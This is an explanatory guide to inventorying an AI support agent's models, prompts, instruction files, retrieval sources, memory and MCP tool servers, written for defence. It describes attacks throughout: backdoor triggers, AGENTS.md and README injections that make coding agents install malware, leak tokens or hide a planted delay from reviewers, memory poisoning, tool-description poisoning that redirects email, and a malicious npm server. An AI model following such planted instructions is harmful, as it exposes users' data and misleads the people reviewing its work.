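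An error is inconvenient, but it forces someone to choose a new model and update the inventory. Google instead redirects requests to a newer model, which keeps the agent running but leaves the inventory wrong. In its guide to model names, Google wrote that stable models "usually don't change" and gave gemini-3.5-flash as the example. On 8 October 2026, less than five months after releasing that model, Google announced that requests for it now go to Gemini 3.6 Flash. It also redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to 3.8 Flash. A shop that had followed the advice and pinned a stable name would have been using a different model without changing its code.

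The replacement can be a different class of model. On 18 September Google said that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice. Since 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to 3.8 Flash, which has different rules for calling tools. Google will also redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December. Releasebot notes that Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks, which makes a request slower and more expensive. Google announced these changes, so the shop could learn of them from the release notes, but nothing in its inventory would prompt it to check them.

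The outcome also depends on where the shop buys the model. Google says a request for a retired model on its separate cloud service usually produces an error. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it sells, so it may still offer a model that is no longer available from Anthropic's service. The shop therefore needs to record the platform along with the model's name.

Anthropic says its customers can download a list of their usage by model and by access key, which they can check against their own inventory. If the inventory lists one model and the download shows two, somebody has an agent that isn't in the inventory.

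### Changes behind a fixed name

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so a company whose staff used ChatGPT could not have detected the change from a record of the model's name and the dates of use. The dates would still have helped it find the affected conversations once OpenAI explained what had happened. A company using a dated snapshot through OpenAI's programming interface had a better record, because the update was a new model and did not change the snapshot.

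Pinning would not have helped with the faults that Anthropic described in September 2025, because the weights were correct and the errors were in the systems running them. Three faults overlapped during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another caused stray characters, such as Thai letters in an English answer. The third, in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, interfered with the choice of the next word.

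The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. A customer whose inventory listed the exact snapshot name had a correct entry throughout. Even regular testing could have missed the early stage. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a 20-question test would have had an 85% chance of missing the fault. Saved answers with the time of each request would have been more useful, because the customer could have checked them when Anthropic published the dates of the fault.

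Anthropic promises that the weights and configuration behind a model name stay fixed, but now states that it can change the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word. These changes occasionally alter behaviour slightly, and Anthropic advises customers who notice a difference to suspect those components first. OpenAI also runs checks around its models. One monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour during agent work and can stop a conversation.

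A more recent fault would have mattered to the shop, whose customers send photographs of cracked kettles. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it reported that it had fixed a bug in how the service prepared images, which had made both models worse at understanding them. The fix did not change the models' names. OpenAI recommended that customers who use images repeat their tests and retry affected work. To do this, the shop would need to know which refund decisions between those dates involved photographs and which model made each one. An inventory could show which model the agent used and when, but the shop would need the agent's logs to identify the decisions.

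### How models have carried attacks

Loading a downloaded model can run malicious code before the model generates any output. Many older models are stored in *pickle*, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data, and a program that loads the file may run those instructions. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face with malicious code in their pickle files. The attackers had packed the files in an unusual way, and the site's scanner did not flag them.

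The shop's hash would have matched, since the malicious file was exactly what the attackers had published. Recording the file format would have been more useful, because the shop could then have refused all pickle files from unknown publishers, or accepted only formats such as safetensors, which hold the weights without any instructions to run. The hash becomes useful after a public report, when the shop can use it to check whether it has one of the two files.

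Hashes work much better against the reuse of abandoned names. An address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, showed in September 2025 that after an owner deleted an account, someone else could register its name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that loaded the model by name would then download the new owner's files. The researchers also found affected models in the catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

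In an inventory, the model's name, address and even producer would have looked right. A pinned commit would have exposed the switch, because the new repository would not have contained that commit and the download would have failed. The hash of the weights would also have differed. This is a good reason to require both fields for downloaded models, although Chu's proposed inventory format for agents makes the hash optional.

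Sometimes the malicious part is in the model's weights. A *backdoor* is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Chu describes fine-tuned models on public sites as one route for backdoors, and notes that backdoors survive ordinary functional tests because a tester is unlikely to type the trigger. Wan and colleagues, whom Chu cites, needed as few as 100 poisoned training examples to control a model's answers when a trigger phrase appeared. Chu also cites NeuroStrike, presented at a security conference in 2026, which attacks individual neurons in safety-trained models.

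No field alone would reveal a backdoor. Lineage narrows the search, since the shop can ask who fine-tuned the model and with what data. If an attacker uploaded an altered copy of a well-known model, comparing its hash with the original maker's would show that it had changed. But every legitimate fine-tune changes the hash too, so the comparison is useful only for copies that are supposed to be exact. For fine-tuned models, the shop has to rely on the reputation of whoever did the fine-tuning, whose name is in the inventory.

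### Certificates for hosted models

Since customers cannot hash a hosted model, Chu proposes that the provider issue a certificate that ties the model's name to one version of its service. This is similar to the certificates browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. A customer's software could check the certificate without access to the weights. Chu would store the certificate in the inventory's hash field and add a separate field for the safety training method the provider declares.

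This would help with several of the cases above. If the certificate for chat-latest named the snapshot behind it, the shop's software could detect each change and record the date. It could also detect when a request for Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a service with a certificate for 3.6. The software would have to check regularly, because a certificate saved only when the shop set up its agent would go out of date like any other entry.

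A certificate that covered only the model's version would not have revealed Anthropic's 2025 faults or OpenAI's image bug, because those problems lay in the service around the model. A provider could extend the certificate to the serving software, but might then have to issue a new one for every routine update, and customers would have trouble telling which updates mattered.

Chu argues that certificates would let an inventory cover closed models fully, but concedes that customers would still depend on the provider's honesty. That is a large concession, because a certificate is a signed promise from the company whose conduct is in question, whereas a hash lets the shop check a file for itself. Still, a signed promise about a particular version would be valuable in a dispute, and a customer could check it automatically.

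Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's pages on model names and retirement dates do not mention such a certificate. Anthropic's written guarantee that a name keeps the same weights comes closest in substance, but a program cannot verify it. OpenAI publishes machine-readable shutdown dates, but they cover only when a name will stop working.

### The support agent's entry

Suppose the shop decides against heron-8b and gets Claude Haiku 5.5 directly from Anthropic instead. Its model entry could look like this. The dates of use and the test result are invented.

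| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Name requested | claude-haiku-5-5 | The shop's settings |
| Name returned | claude-haiku-5-5 | The agent's logs |
| Producer and supplier | Anthropic for both | The shop's account |
| Platform | Claude API | The shop's settings |
| Type of name | Fixed snapshot | Anthropic's documentation |
| In use since | 2 November 2026 | The agent's logs |
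| Earliest retirement | 7 October 2027 | Anthropic's documentation |
| Hash of the weights | Unknown | |
| Base model and fine-tuning | Unknown | |
| Tokenizer version | Unknown | |
| Quantization | Unknown | |
| Version of the serving software | Unknown | |
| Provider certificate | None | |
| Latest test | 3 December 2026, 47 of 50 sample refunds correct | The shop's tests |

Anthropic could fill in most of the five unknown rows. Until it does, the test result is the shop's best chance of noticing a change in the service, so the shop should repeat the same 50 cases on a schedule and keep the old results. A fall from 47 to 46 could easily be chance, but a fall to 35 would be a reason to check Anthropic's announcements and have a person review recent refunds.

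## Recording prompts, instruction files, retrieval sources and memory

Editing an agent's prompt can change its behavior even when its model stays the same. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI's statement that the change was unauthorized and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

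Prompts often sit in a database or on a settings page, which package scanners don't check, and editing one doesn't change any package version. A similar change to program code would normally go out as a new release, with a version number that an inventory can record. A prompt therefore needs its own entry, with a hash of the approved text. Every few minutes, a program could then compare that hash with the hash of the prompt in use and raise an alarm if they differ.

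xAI could state the time of the change a day later, so it evidently had some record of it. But a record of this kind prevents little unless somebody checks it against what is running. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

### From template to prompt

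Most system prompts start as a template, a text with gaps that a program fills in for each request. This is called *rendering*. The prompts that xAI publishes, for example, are in Jinja, a language for writing templates. The shop's staff write only a small part of the final input, because tillflow renders their template and adds everything else the model needs.

| Part of the input | Who can change it | When it changes |
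|---|---|---|
| Template | The shop's staff | When someone edits it |
| Variables, such as the date and the customer's name | The program and the customer | With every request |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the MCP servers | At any time |
| Policy passages | Whoever edits the returns policy | With every question, because the search picks different ones |
| Saved notes | The agent, using earlier conversations | After any conversation |
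| Message | The customer | With every request |

A hash of the template covers only the first row. If the index holds 400 passages and tillflow inserts two of them, there are 79,800 possible pairs, all with the same template hash. The hash identifies the standing instructions the shop used, but two customers with the same complaint on the same day could still get different answers because the model read different passages.

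Even a user's name can change an agent's answers if it is inserted into the prompt. In December 2024 the programmer Simon Willison described research on Grok, whose system prompt then began with the user's name, handle and location. This meant an attacker could plant text that affected Grok's answers only for a particular person or in a particular country. A tester who wasn't targeted would see nothing wrong, and the prompt template would still match its recorded hash.

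The shop may not be able to see the whole input either. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists the prompts that xAI publishes, including text that xAI adds before the input when other companies use Grok through its API. A company's record of everything it sent to Grok would therefore lack the start of the model's input. A provider could also add such text without disclosing it.

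### How much to keep

The shop could keep each version of the template, the full rendered prompt for every request, or a log that identifies what went into each request without copying the text. To compare how much storage these options need, suppose the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, each conversation takes five model requests, and the average input is 32 kilobytes of text.

| | Template versions | Full rendered prompts | Per-request log |
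|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop keeps | The text, its hash, who edited it and when | All the text sent to the model | Time, model name, template hash, identifiers of passages and notes, tool calls |
| Storage per year | Under 1 megabyte | About 117 gigabytes | About 4 gigabytes |
| Personal data | None, if staff keep it out of the template | Names, addresses, complaints and anything else customers type | Order numbers and times |
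| A question it can answer | Which instructions were in force on Tuesday night? | What did the model read before it approved this refund? | Which refunds relied on the altered passage? |

Even the largest of these costs little to store, so the main reason not to keep everything is privacy. Willison (2026) reported in July that xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, had been uploading users' entire working folders to the company's cloud storage. One user who ran it in a home folder said the upload included a password database, private keys, documents and photos. xAI turned the feature off, and Musk promised to delete the data. The shop's agent reads less than a coding agent, but a full copy of its inputs would still be valuable to thieves.

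*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends versioned logs with personal details removed where necessary. But an attacker would be most likely to hide an instruction in the customer's free-text note, so if the shop's software deletes all free text before saving, it also deletes evidence that an investigator would need.

A sensible compromise would be to keep template versions permanently, the log for about a year, and full prompts for a few weeks, with only a few people able to read those prompts. If the shop also keeps old versions of its documents, it can use the log to reconstruct most of an older prompt. Adding a hash of the full rendered prompt to each log entry would let the shop check whether a reconstruction is exact.

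Having the exact text of a prompt helps in finding the cause of a failure, as Grok's next failure showed. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the prompt and looked at how the answers changed. It blamed several lines, including one that praised Grok for not being afraid to offend people. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports xAI's explanation that an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt.

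By then xAI was publishing its prompts, and Willison had already looked through them and guessed which lines were responsible. He guessed wrong because the lines xAI later blamed had never appeared in the published files. Willison noted that xAI updated those files by hand and urged it to publish each prompt automatically when it went into use. A private inventory that relies on employees remembering to copy in each new prompt will also be wrong sooner or later, and an investigator who trusts it will look for the fault in the wrong place.

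Willison also relayed an objection from Ian Bicking, another programmer. Bicking doubted that the prompt was the real cause, because a small edit would not push other companies' models into racism. If he is right, the model and the prompt were both at fault, and an investigator would need to know which versions were running together. A prompt that is harmless with one model may be harmful with another, so the shop should repeat its 50 sample refunds when either changes.

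### Instruction files

Anyone who can write to a coding agent's working folder can add to the agent's prompt through an instruction file such as AGENTS.md. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex loads AGENTS.md before starting work and trusts the file for the whole session.

In April 2026, security researchers at the chip company NVIDIA demonstrated one way to abuse instruction files. They built a malicious code library that wrote its own AGENTS.md while a programmer's machine was building the software. The file instructed Codex to insert a five-minute delay into the program and to leave the delay out of the summary that human reviewers read. OpenAI replied that this added little to the existing risk, since a malicious library can already do a lot of damage.

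OpenAI is right that the library is the main problem, and an ordinary SBOM would list it. But an inventory compiled before the build would not include the new file. Removing the library later would leave the file in place, and Codex would keep following it. NVIDIA recommends pinning exact versions of libraries and protecting AGENTS.md against changes.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026) describes what appears to be a real attack. The company sells monitoring for agents, and its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a package already known to be malicious. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. The file was 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads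 folder*, Markovic (2026) explains that the length and dull tone help the attack, because agents refuse a short request to install the package.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a file to Downloads under any name without a click, but did not establish that this happened to the customer. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notice, while Brave asked first. The attack is therefore easier to notice than Forever Security suggests, at least when someone is at the screen.

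In the company's own tests, Codex ran the malicious installation in more than 90% of attempts, though most of these used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file that redirected the agent's traffic, including the user's login token. It worked about half the time. They found Claude harder to fool, but the two rates don't measure by how much because they come from different attacks. Codex follows the file only in folders it trusts, which include Downloads once the user has worked there. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that these figures come from a company with a product to sell.

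An inventory of the customer's software projects would have missed the file, since Downloads is not a project. A log of the location and hash of each instruction file the agent loaded at the start of a session would have been more useful. An AGENTS.md in Downloads would have looked odd to anyone who read the log, and a program could have blocked any file whose hash was not on an approved list. The agent's settings also need an entry, because in the Codex attack the file made the agent change settings that apply to the whole computer, and deleting the file afterwards would not have undone the damage.

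An agent can also start reading different files when its maker updates it. According to Cornelißen, since September 2026 Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in folders that have no CLAUDE.md. An AGENTS.md file that it ignored in August may now contain instructions it follows, even though nobody has edited the file.

Other documents can have much the same effect. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which instructions hidden in README files, which explain how to set up a project, led agents to send private data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. A list of instruction files would omit READMEs. Hashing everything in the project folder would cover them, and most programmers' version-control software already does this.

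An ordinary inventory is much more helpful when the dangerous text is part of a package. In July 2025, an outsider used an access token with excessive permissions in Amazon's build system to add a prompt to the Q extension, an AI assistant for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The prompt instructed the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped it in version 1.84.0, then withdrew that version and replaced it with 1.85.0. Amazon said that a formatting mistake had kept the prompt from running and that no customers' resources were affected.

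Before the news broke, version 1.84.0 would have passed every check of its hash and publisher, because Amazon had released it. Afterwards, a company could search its inventories for that version number and find within minutes which machines to update. Nobody could do the same for the Grok prompt or the file in Downloads, because neither had a public version number.

### Retrieval sources

To build the returns-policy index, the shop's search software splits the policy into passages and runs each one through an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer writes about a cracked kettle, the software converts the message the same way and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the message's.

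The choice of embedding model therefore affects what the agent reads. Suppose the current model compares the kettle message with two passages and gives the one on damaged goods a similarity score of 0.82 and the one on unwanted gifts 0.79. A newer version might score them 0.80 and 0.81. If the software inserts only the best match, the agent would then read about unwanted gifts, even though no document in the index has changed. The inventory's entry for an index needs to record the search settings, including the embedding model, as well as the documents.

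| Field | Entry for the returns-policy index | What the shop could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The policy folder on the shop's network | The index uses an old copy from somewhere else |
| Who can edit the source | Four customer-service managers | An outsider can add text |
| Document hashes | 12 documents, one hash each | Someone has changed the policy |
| Build date | 1 December 2026 | The policy has changed since, but the index has not |
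| Passage length | 300 words | An exception ends up in a separate passage from its rule |
| Embedding model | Name and version | The search ranks the same passages differently |
| Passages inserted | Two | The model reads more or less of the policy |

The shop can also combine the 12 document hashes into one by hashing the list of them. A program then checks only one value each night. If it changes, comparing the old and new lists shows which document is different, which makes a poisoned paragraph easier to trace. A person still has to read the document, because the hash changes whether a manager corrected a typing error or an attacker added a sentence.

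The shop can pin a folder it controls, but not the live web. If it lets its agent read couriers' websites, the inventory can list the permitted addresses, and the log can record when the agent fetched each page and a hash of the text it received. The hash is of little use without a copy of the text, because the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates, and a website can show one version to agents and another to people. The shop therefore has to save copies or accept that it may never find out what the agent read.

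The name of a retrieval source can reveal little about its contents, as Grok's use of posts on X shows. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer posted instructions on X next to an invented word. When someone later asked Grok about that word, Grok found the post and replied with the poem Stelzer had asked for. An inventory that listed "posts on X" as a retrieval source would have been accurate, but millions of people could add text to that source.

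An email inbox is similar, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed in 2025. A specially written email could lead Copilot to expose private data without the user clicking on anything. For this kind of source, the most useful field records who can add text, since the shop can use it to decide which sources to keep away from an agent that can issue refunds.

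### Memory

Memory is harder to record than an index because it is supposed to change. A hash of the whole store would differ after almost every conversation, so a mismatch would not indicate a problem. The shop can pin the software that manages the memory and the rules for using it: where the notes are kept, what the agent may save, how long notes last and whether different customers share the same notes. Qi and colleagues also recommend limits on retention and access.

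The notes need provenance. For each one, the shop can record when the agent wrote it, in which conversation, and whether it came from a customer, a tool or the agent's own reasoning. Suppose a customer falsely writes that the manager has waived the photograph requirement, and the agent saves this as a fact. Next month the note looks like any other, and the agent approves a refund without a photograph. If the note identifies the conversation it came from, the shop can find the false statement and delete every other note from the same source.

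Chu describes a longer version of this attack, in which an agent reads a malicious web page during a routine search and saves part of it to memory, and weeks later the saved text affects an unrelated task. Someone who examined only the later conversation would find no malicious input from the user or the web. A log of which notes went into each request would let an investigator trace the text to the original page.

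MINJA, a 2025 study that Chu cites, measured how easily an ordinary user could plant such notes. The attacker could send questions and read the answers but had no direct access to the memory. The agents saved records of past tasks and used similar ones as examples for new tasks, including tasks from other users. The attacker worded questions so that the agent would write misleading reasoning into its own records. The study tested this on agents that worked with medical records, shopped online and answered general questions.

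Chu reports that 98.2% of injection attempts put a bad record into memory. The record harms another user only if the agent retrieves it for that user's task and follows it, which happened less often. The result also depends on users sharing a memory. If the shop keeps each customer's notes separate, an attacker can poison only the notes on their own account, which could still be enough for refund fraud but wouldn't affect other customers. An entry for memory should therefore state who shares it.

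None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that build up over several conversations. The shop therefore has little evidence about which defences work, and it would be wise to keep dated copies of the memory so that it can restore one from before an attack. These copies create a privacy problem, because a customer who asks the shop to delete their data will expect it to delete the copies too.

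### Keeping the text confidential

Many companies don't want to disclose their prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that of eight leading AI developers, only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their main products. Anthropic's published prompts covered its own apps but left out the tool descriptions.

Companies have good reasons to keep prompts secret. A prompt can contain months of work that a competitor could copy quickly, and it can also help attackers. If the shop's prompt allows refunds under £20 without a photograph, a fraudster who reads it will know to keep claims below that amount. Friedman and Leiserson's idea of visible gaps applies here too, since an entry can show that a prompt exists without revealing its contents.

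The shop could give a business partner the prompt's hash, the date of its last change and the name of the person responsible. In a dispute, the shop could produce the prompt's text, and the partner could check it against the hash received earlier. Such a record would have been enough to expose the unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt, provided that the hash came from the running system and that xAI had announced its legitimate changes.

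But a hash would let anyone with a leaked copy of the prompt confirm that the copy is genuine. And if the text is short, such as a note about one customer, someone could guess likely wordings and hash each one until they found a match. The shop can prevent both by adding a long random value to the text before hashing and revealing that value only to people entitled to check.

A more serious limitation is that a hash shows the partner only that something changed, not whether the change was an improvement or an attack. People need the full text to compare versions. For example, Willison (2026) used Claude Code to turn Anthropic's archive of published prompts into a version history, so that readers could see which sentences had changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

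If a prompt has to stay private, a trusted outsider could read it in confidence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already similarly asks developers who sign it to include the system prompt in a report on the model. The shop could show its prompt to an auditor and give everyone else the hash of the version the auditor read.

The shop should also assume that its prompt will leak. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, contains the purported full prompts of OpenAI and Google products, which neither company published. The prompt should therefore never contain passwords or customers' details, whether or not the inventory includes its text. A refund limit is safer in the program that issues refunds, because a customer who has read the prompt can't bypass the limit by persuading the agent.

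The auditor should compare the prompt with a sample of real refunds, because the agent may issue refunds over £50 without a manager's approval even if the prompt requires it. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI safe requires more than constraining its instructions* warns against treating written instructions as evidence of what a system does, and argues that assessors have to examine its outputs.

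## Recording tools and the servers that provide them

Tool descriptions go into the same model input as the system prompt, but people outside the company often write them. For each of the shop's two MCP servers, the inventory has to cover both the tool descriptions and the program that runs the tools.

### From connection to tool call

The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol, the project that maintains the standard, plans to release the next one on 30 March 2027. According to the project's *Key Changes* (2026), each request now carries its own version number, which replaces the opening handshake agents and servers used to agree on a version. When a customer writes about a cracked kettle, tillflow and the servers go through these steps.

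| Step | What happens | How someone could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Tillflow starts the email server on the shop's machine, or contacts the order database's address with a credential | A malicious package can run harmful code at once; a stranger can take over an abandoned address |
| Identification | The server states its name and version | It can state any name and version |
| Manifest | The server sends its *tool manifest*, the list of its tools with their names, descriptions and input formats | The operator can hide instructions in a description, or change one after the shop has approved it |
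| Model input | Tillflow copies the manifest into the model's input | One server's text can change how the model uses another server's tools |
| Call | The model asks for a tool, and tillflow sends the server the details, such as an order number | The operator can keep or pass on whatever the server receives |
| Result | The server runs its code, and tillflow adds the answer to the model's input | The code can do something extra, and the answer can contain instructions |

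The Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python programmers describes a server's name and version as self-reported and unverified, and warns developers not to base security decisions on them.

A server must also specify how long tillflow may reuse its copy of the manifest. If the email server specifies one hour, a new description could take up to an hour to reach the model. Tillflow can subscribe to change notices, but a dishonest operator would not send one. The shop's software should therefore check the manifest every time tillflow fetches it, before the model reads it.

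The library that tillflow uses to communicate with servers can have flaws too. A flaw in the official Python library could let a malicious server redirect a login exchange and steal credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it. The shop can look up which version of the library tillflow uses in an ordinary SBOM and upgrade.

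### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

*Tool poisoning* means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. Invariant Labs, a company that makes security software for agents, first reported it in *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). Its researchers built a tool that appeared to add two numbers, but the tool's description also instructed the model to read private files on the user's computer and send their contents along with the numbers. Cursor, a popular coding agent, did so. It asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog did not show everything being sent, so the user could not see that it included a key from those files.

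In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a legitimate email server and a malicious server that provided a tool for adding numbers. The tool's description contained a false rule about how to address emails. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient.

The agent did not need to call the malicious tool for this to work. Someone investigating the misdirected emails would find only calls to the legitimate server, and might wrongly blame its developer. If the shop later adds a courier's tracking server, that server's descriptions could change how the agent sends refund confirmations. A log of each request should therefore identify every manifest in the model's input, including those whose tools the agent never used.

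Reading a server's tool descriptions before approving it helps only until the operator changes them. Invariant Labs called such a swap a "rug pull" and recommended pinning both the server's version and its tool descriptions, using a hash to detect changes. Ten days later it released a scanner, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), that looks for hidden instructions and swapped manifests. Snyk, which sells security scanners, now offers it as an open-source project.

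SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* reports that a January 2026 paper measured attack success rates of up to 84.2% across 12 agents. That figure is a maximum, and it doesn't show how a typical agent performs or how many real servers contain poisoned tool descriptions. Hou and colleagues' preliminary figure of 5% is a better guide to how many servers do, though it covers only open-source servers, whose descriptions anyone can read.

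### What to record about each server

The shop's entries could look like this. The names and values are invented.

| Field | Email server | Order-database server |
|---|---|---|
| Server | larkmail-mcp | Tillworks Orders |
| Publisher | The npm account "larkmail" | Tillworks, which sells the order system |
| How the shop checked the publisher | The developer's own website links to the package | The address is in the shop's contract |
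| Package version or remote address | 1.4.0 | mcp.tillworks.example |
| Package hash | b07e…41fd | None, because the shop has no copy |
| Protocol version | 2026-07-28 | 2025-11-25 |
| Manifest hash | 71d0…c3aa | 5e98…a214 |
| Credentials, by name | support-mail-token | orders-read-key |
| In use since | 2 November 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| Still maintained | Yes, checked 1 December | Yes, under contract |

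The protocol version affects how far the shop can rely on the manifest hash. Before the July 2026 version, a server could offer different tools on different connections. So if the order database's manifest hash changes between Monday and Tuesday, part of the reason may be that its vendor still uses the November 2025 version.

The entry names each credential but never contains the secret itself, because anyone who stole the inventory could use a secret stored in it. If the email server turns out to be malicious, the shop knows it has to replace support-mail-token. The token's permissions, which need a separate record, determine what a thief could reach with it.

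A program that reads only the agent's source code cannot fill in most of this table. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the code that adds a remote email tool includes a label, an address and a rule that a person must approve each use, but no version or hash. The shop would have to get the manifest from the running agent and have a person look up the publisher's identity.

### Hashing a manifest

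Suppose the email server offers one tool, send_email, and its developer changes the description twice. The hashes are made up, but real ones would also differ completely from each other.

| Date | Description | Manifest hash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November, when the shop approved it | Sends an email to a customer. | 71d0…c3aa |
| 20 November | Sends an email to one customer. | e5f2…0b19 |
| 1 December | The same sentence, followed by an instruction to copy each message to another address | 08be…94d7 |

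As with the returns policy, somebody has to read the text to see that only the December edit is an attack. The shop should therefore keep the full text of each manifest, which takes only a few kilobytes, so that a reviewer can compare the old and new versions. If a server offers 50 tools, a separate hash for each would also show the reviewer which ones changed.

If tillflow refuses every manifest the shop has not approved, the November edit stops the agent from sending email until somebody reads one changed word. That is a minor interruption for a shop with two servers. A company with hundreds of servers would be interrupted so often that its staff might start approving changes without reading them.

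Two manifests with the same tools can also produce different hashes. The July version of MCP recommends that servers always list their tools in the same order, but an older server might not, so the shop's program should sort the tools by name before computing the hash. It should also leave out the reuse time, which the operator may adjust without changing any tool.

The protocol lets a server offer different tools to callers with different permissions. Under a draft extension for file transfers, servers would also omit or replace some tools for programs that do not support the extension. A security scanner that connects with its own account may therefore receive a different manifest from the agent's. A malicious operator could also send the scanner a different manifest deliberately, since the protocol recommends that programs identify themselves in every request. The shop can avoid the problem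 by having tillflow compute the hash from the tool list it is about to give the model.

### When the manifest stays the same

Suppose Tillworks updates "look up order" so that it also copies each customer's address into a marketing database. The tool keeps its name, description and input format, so the manifest hash does not change. If the developer of the email server made a similar update, the package hash would change, because the shop has the package on its own machine.

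In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security company OX Security points out that a remote server can run code entirely different from what its public repository contains, so publishing the code wouldn't prove what the server runs. The shop could look up an invented test order every night and compare the answers. This would reveal a change in the answers, but not whether the server had secretly copied the order. An honest vendor's version number is still worth logging because it shows when ordinary updates happened. For anything a vendor hides, the shop has to rely on its contract and the vendor's reputation.

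A remote server can expose its customers even when its operator is honest. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes a flaw in a server that the German web host Mittwald offered so that customers' AI assistants could manage their hosting accounts. An attacker used the flaw to read session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects. Session tokens are temporary credentials that let the holder act as a logged-in user without a password. Because the server's publisher and address were genuine, a customer's inventory would not have revealed the problem beforehand. After Mittwald's announcement, the inventory would have shown whether the customer used that server and which accounts to check.

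### The Postmark impostor

In September 2025, the code of an email MCP server began stealing messages while its manifest stayed the same. Postmark, an email delivery service, has its own MCP server on GitHub but had never published it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 15 September, a developer with the account name phanpak uploaded a copy to npm and called it postmark-mcp (The Hacker News, 2025).

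The first 15 or so releases worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address. The original email still went out, and the agent that used the tool still got a message confirming it. Koi, a company that sells a gateway for blocking risky packages, noticed the change and wrote to the developer, who did not reply but had deleted the package from npm by 25 September. Copies already on people's machines kept forwarding mail.

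Here is what each field in the shop's entry would have shown if its email server had been postmark-mcp.

| Field | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | phanpak, where a reader would expect Postmark | The same |
| Package version | An ordinary update to 1.0.16 | A match with the public malware record |
| Package hash | A change, as with every update | Proof of which file the shop had |
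| Protocol version | Nothing unusual | Nothing useful |
| Manifest hash | No change | No change |
| Credentials, by name | Nothing unusual | Which Postmark token to replace |
| In use since | Nothing unusual | Which emails to check for hidden copies |

The publisher field is the only one that could have served as a warning from the first day, but only if someone had compared the account name with Postmark's own website, because "phanpak" looks no stranger than many honest developers' names. The scan record in ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* lists other weak signs. The package was new, it named no public source code, and few other packages used it, but the same is true of many legitimate packages in their first week.

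The manifest hash would not have revealed the malicious change to postmark-mcp. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compares the harmless version 1.0.15 with the malicious 1.0.18 and finds only one notable difference, in the code that sends the email. The comparison also shows why an inventory needs the registry's version number. Release 1.0.18 reported its version to agents as 1.0.0, so an inventory that copied that number would have missed the malicious version.

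The package name and version became useful early on 26 September, when OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, published *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The record marks every version from 1.0.16 onward as malicious, so a program could automatically check thousands of inventories against it. By then the malicious code had been available for about eight days.

Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept the extra line out, but the shop would still have been running a stranger's copy of Postmark's software. Koi warns that a tool can be harmless for months before becoming malicious. This one became malicious after two days, according to Snyk's dates, so a rule against installing packages less than a month old would have blocked it.

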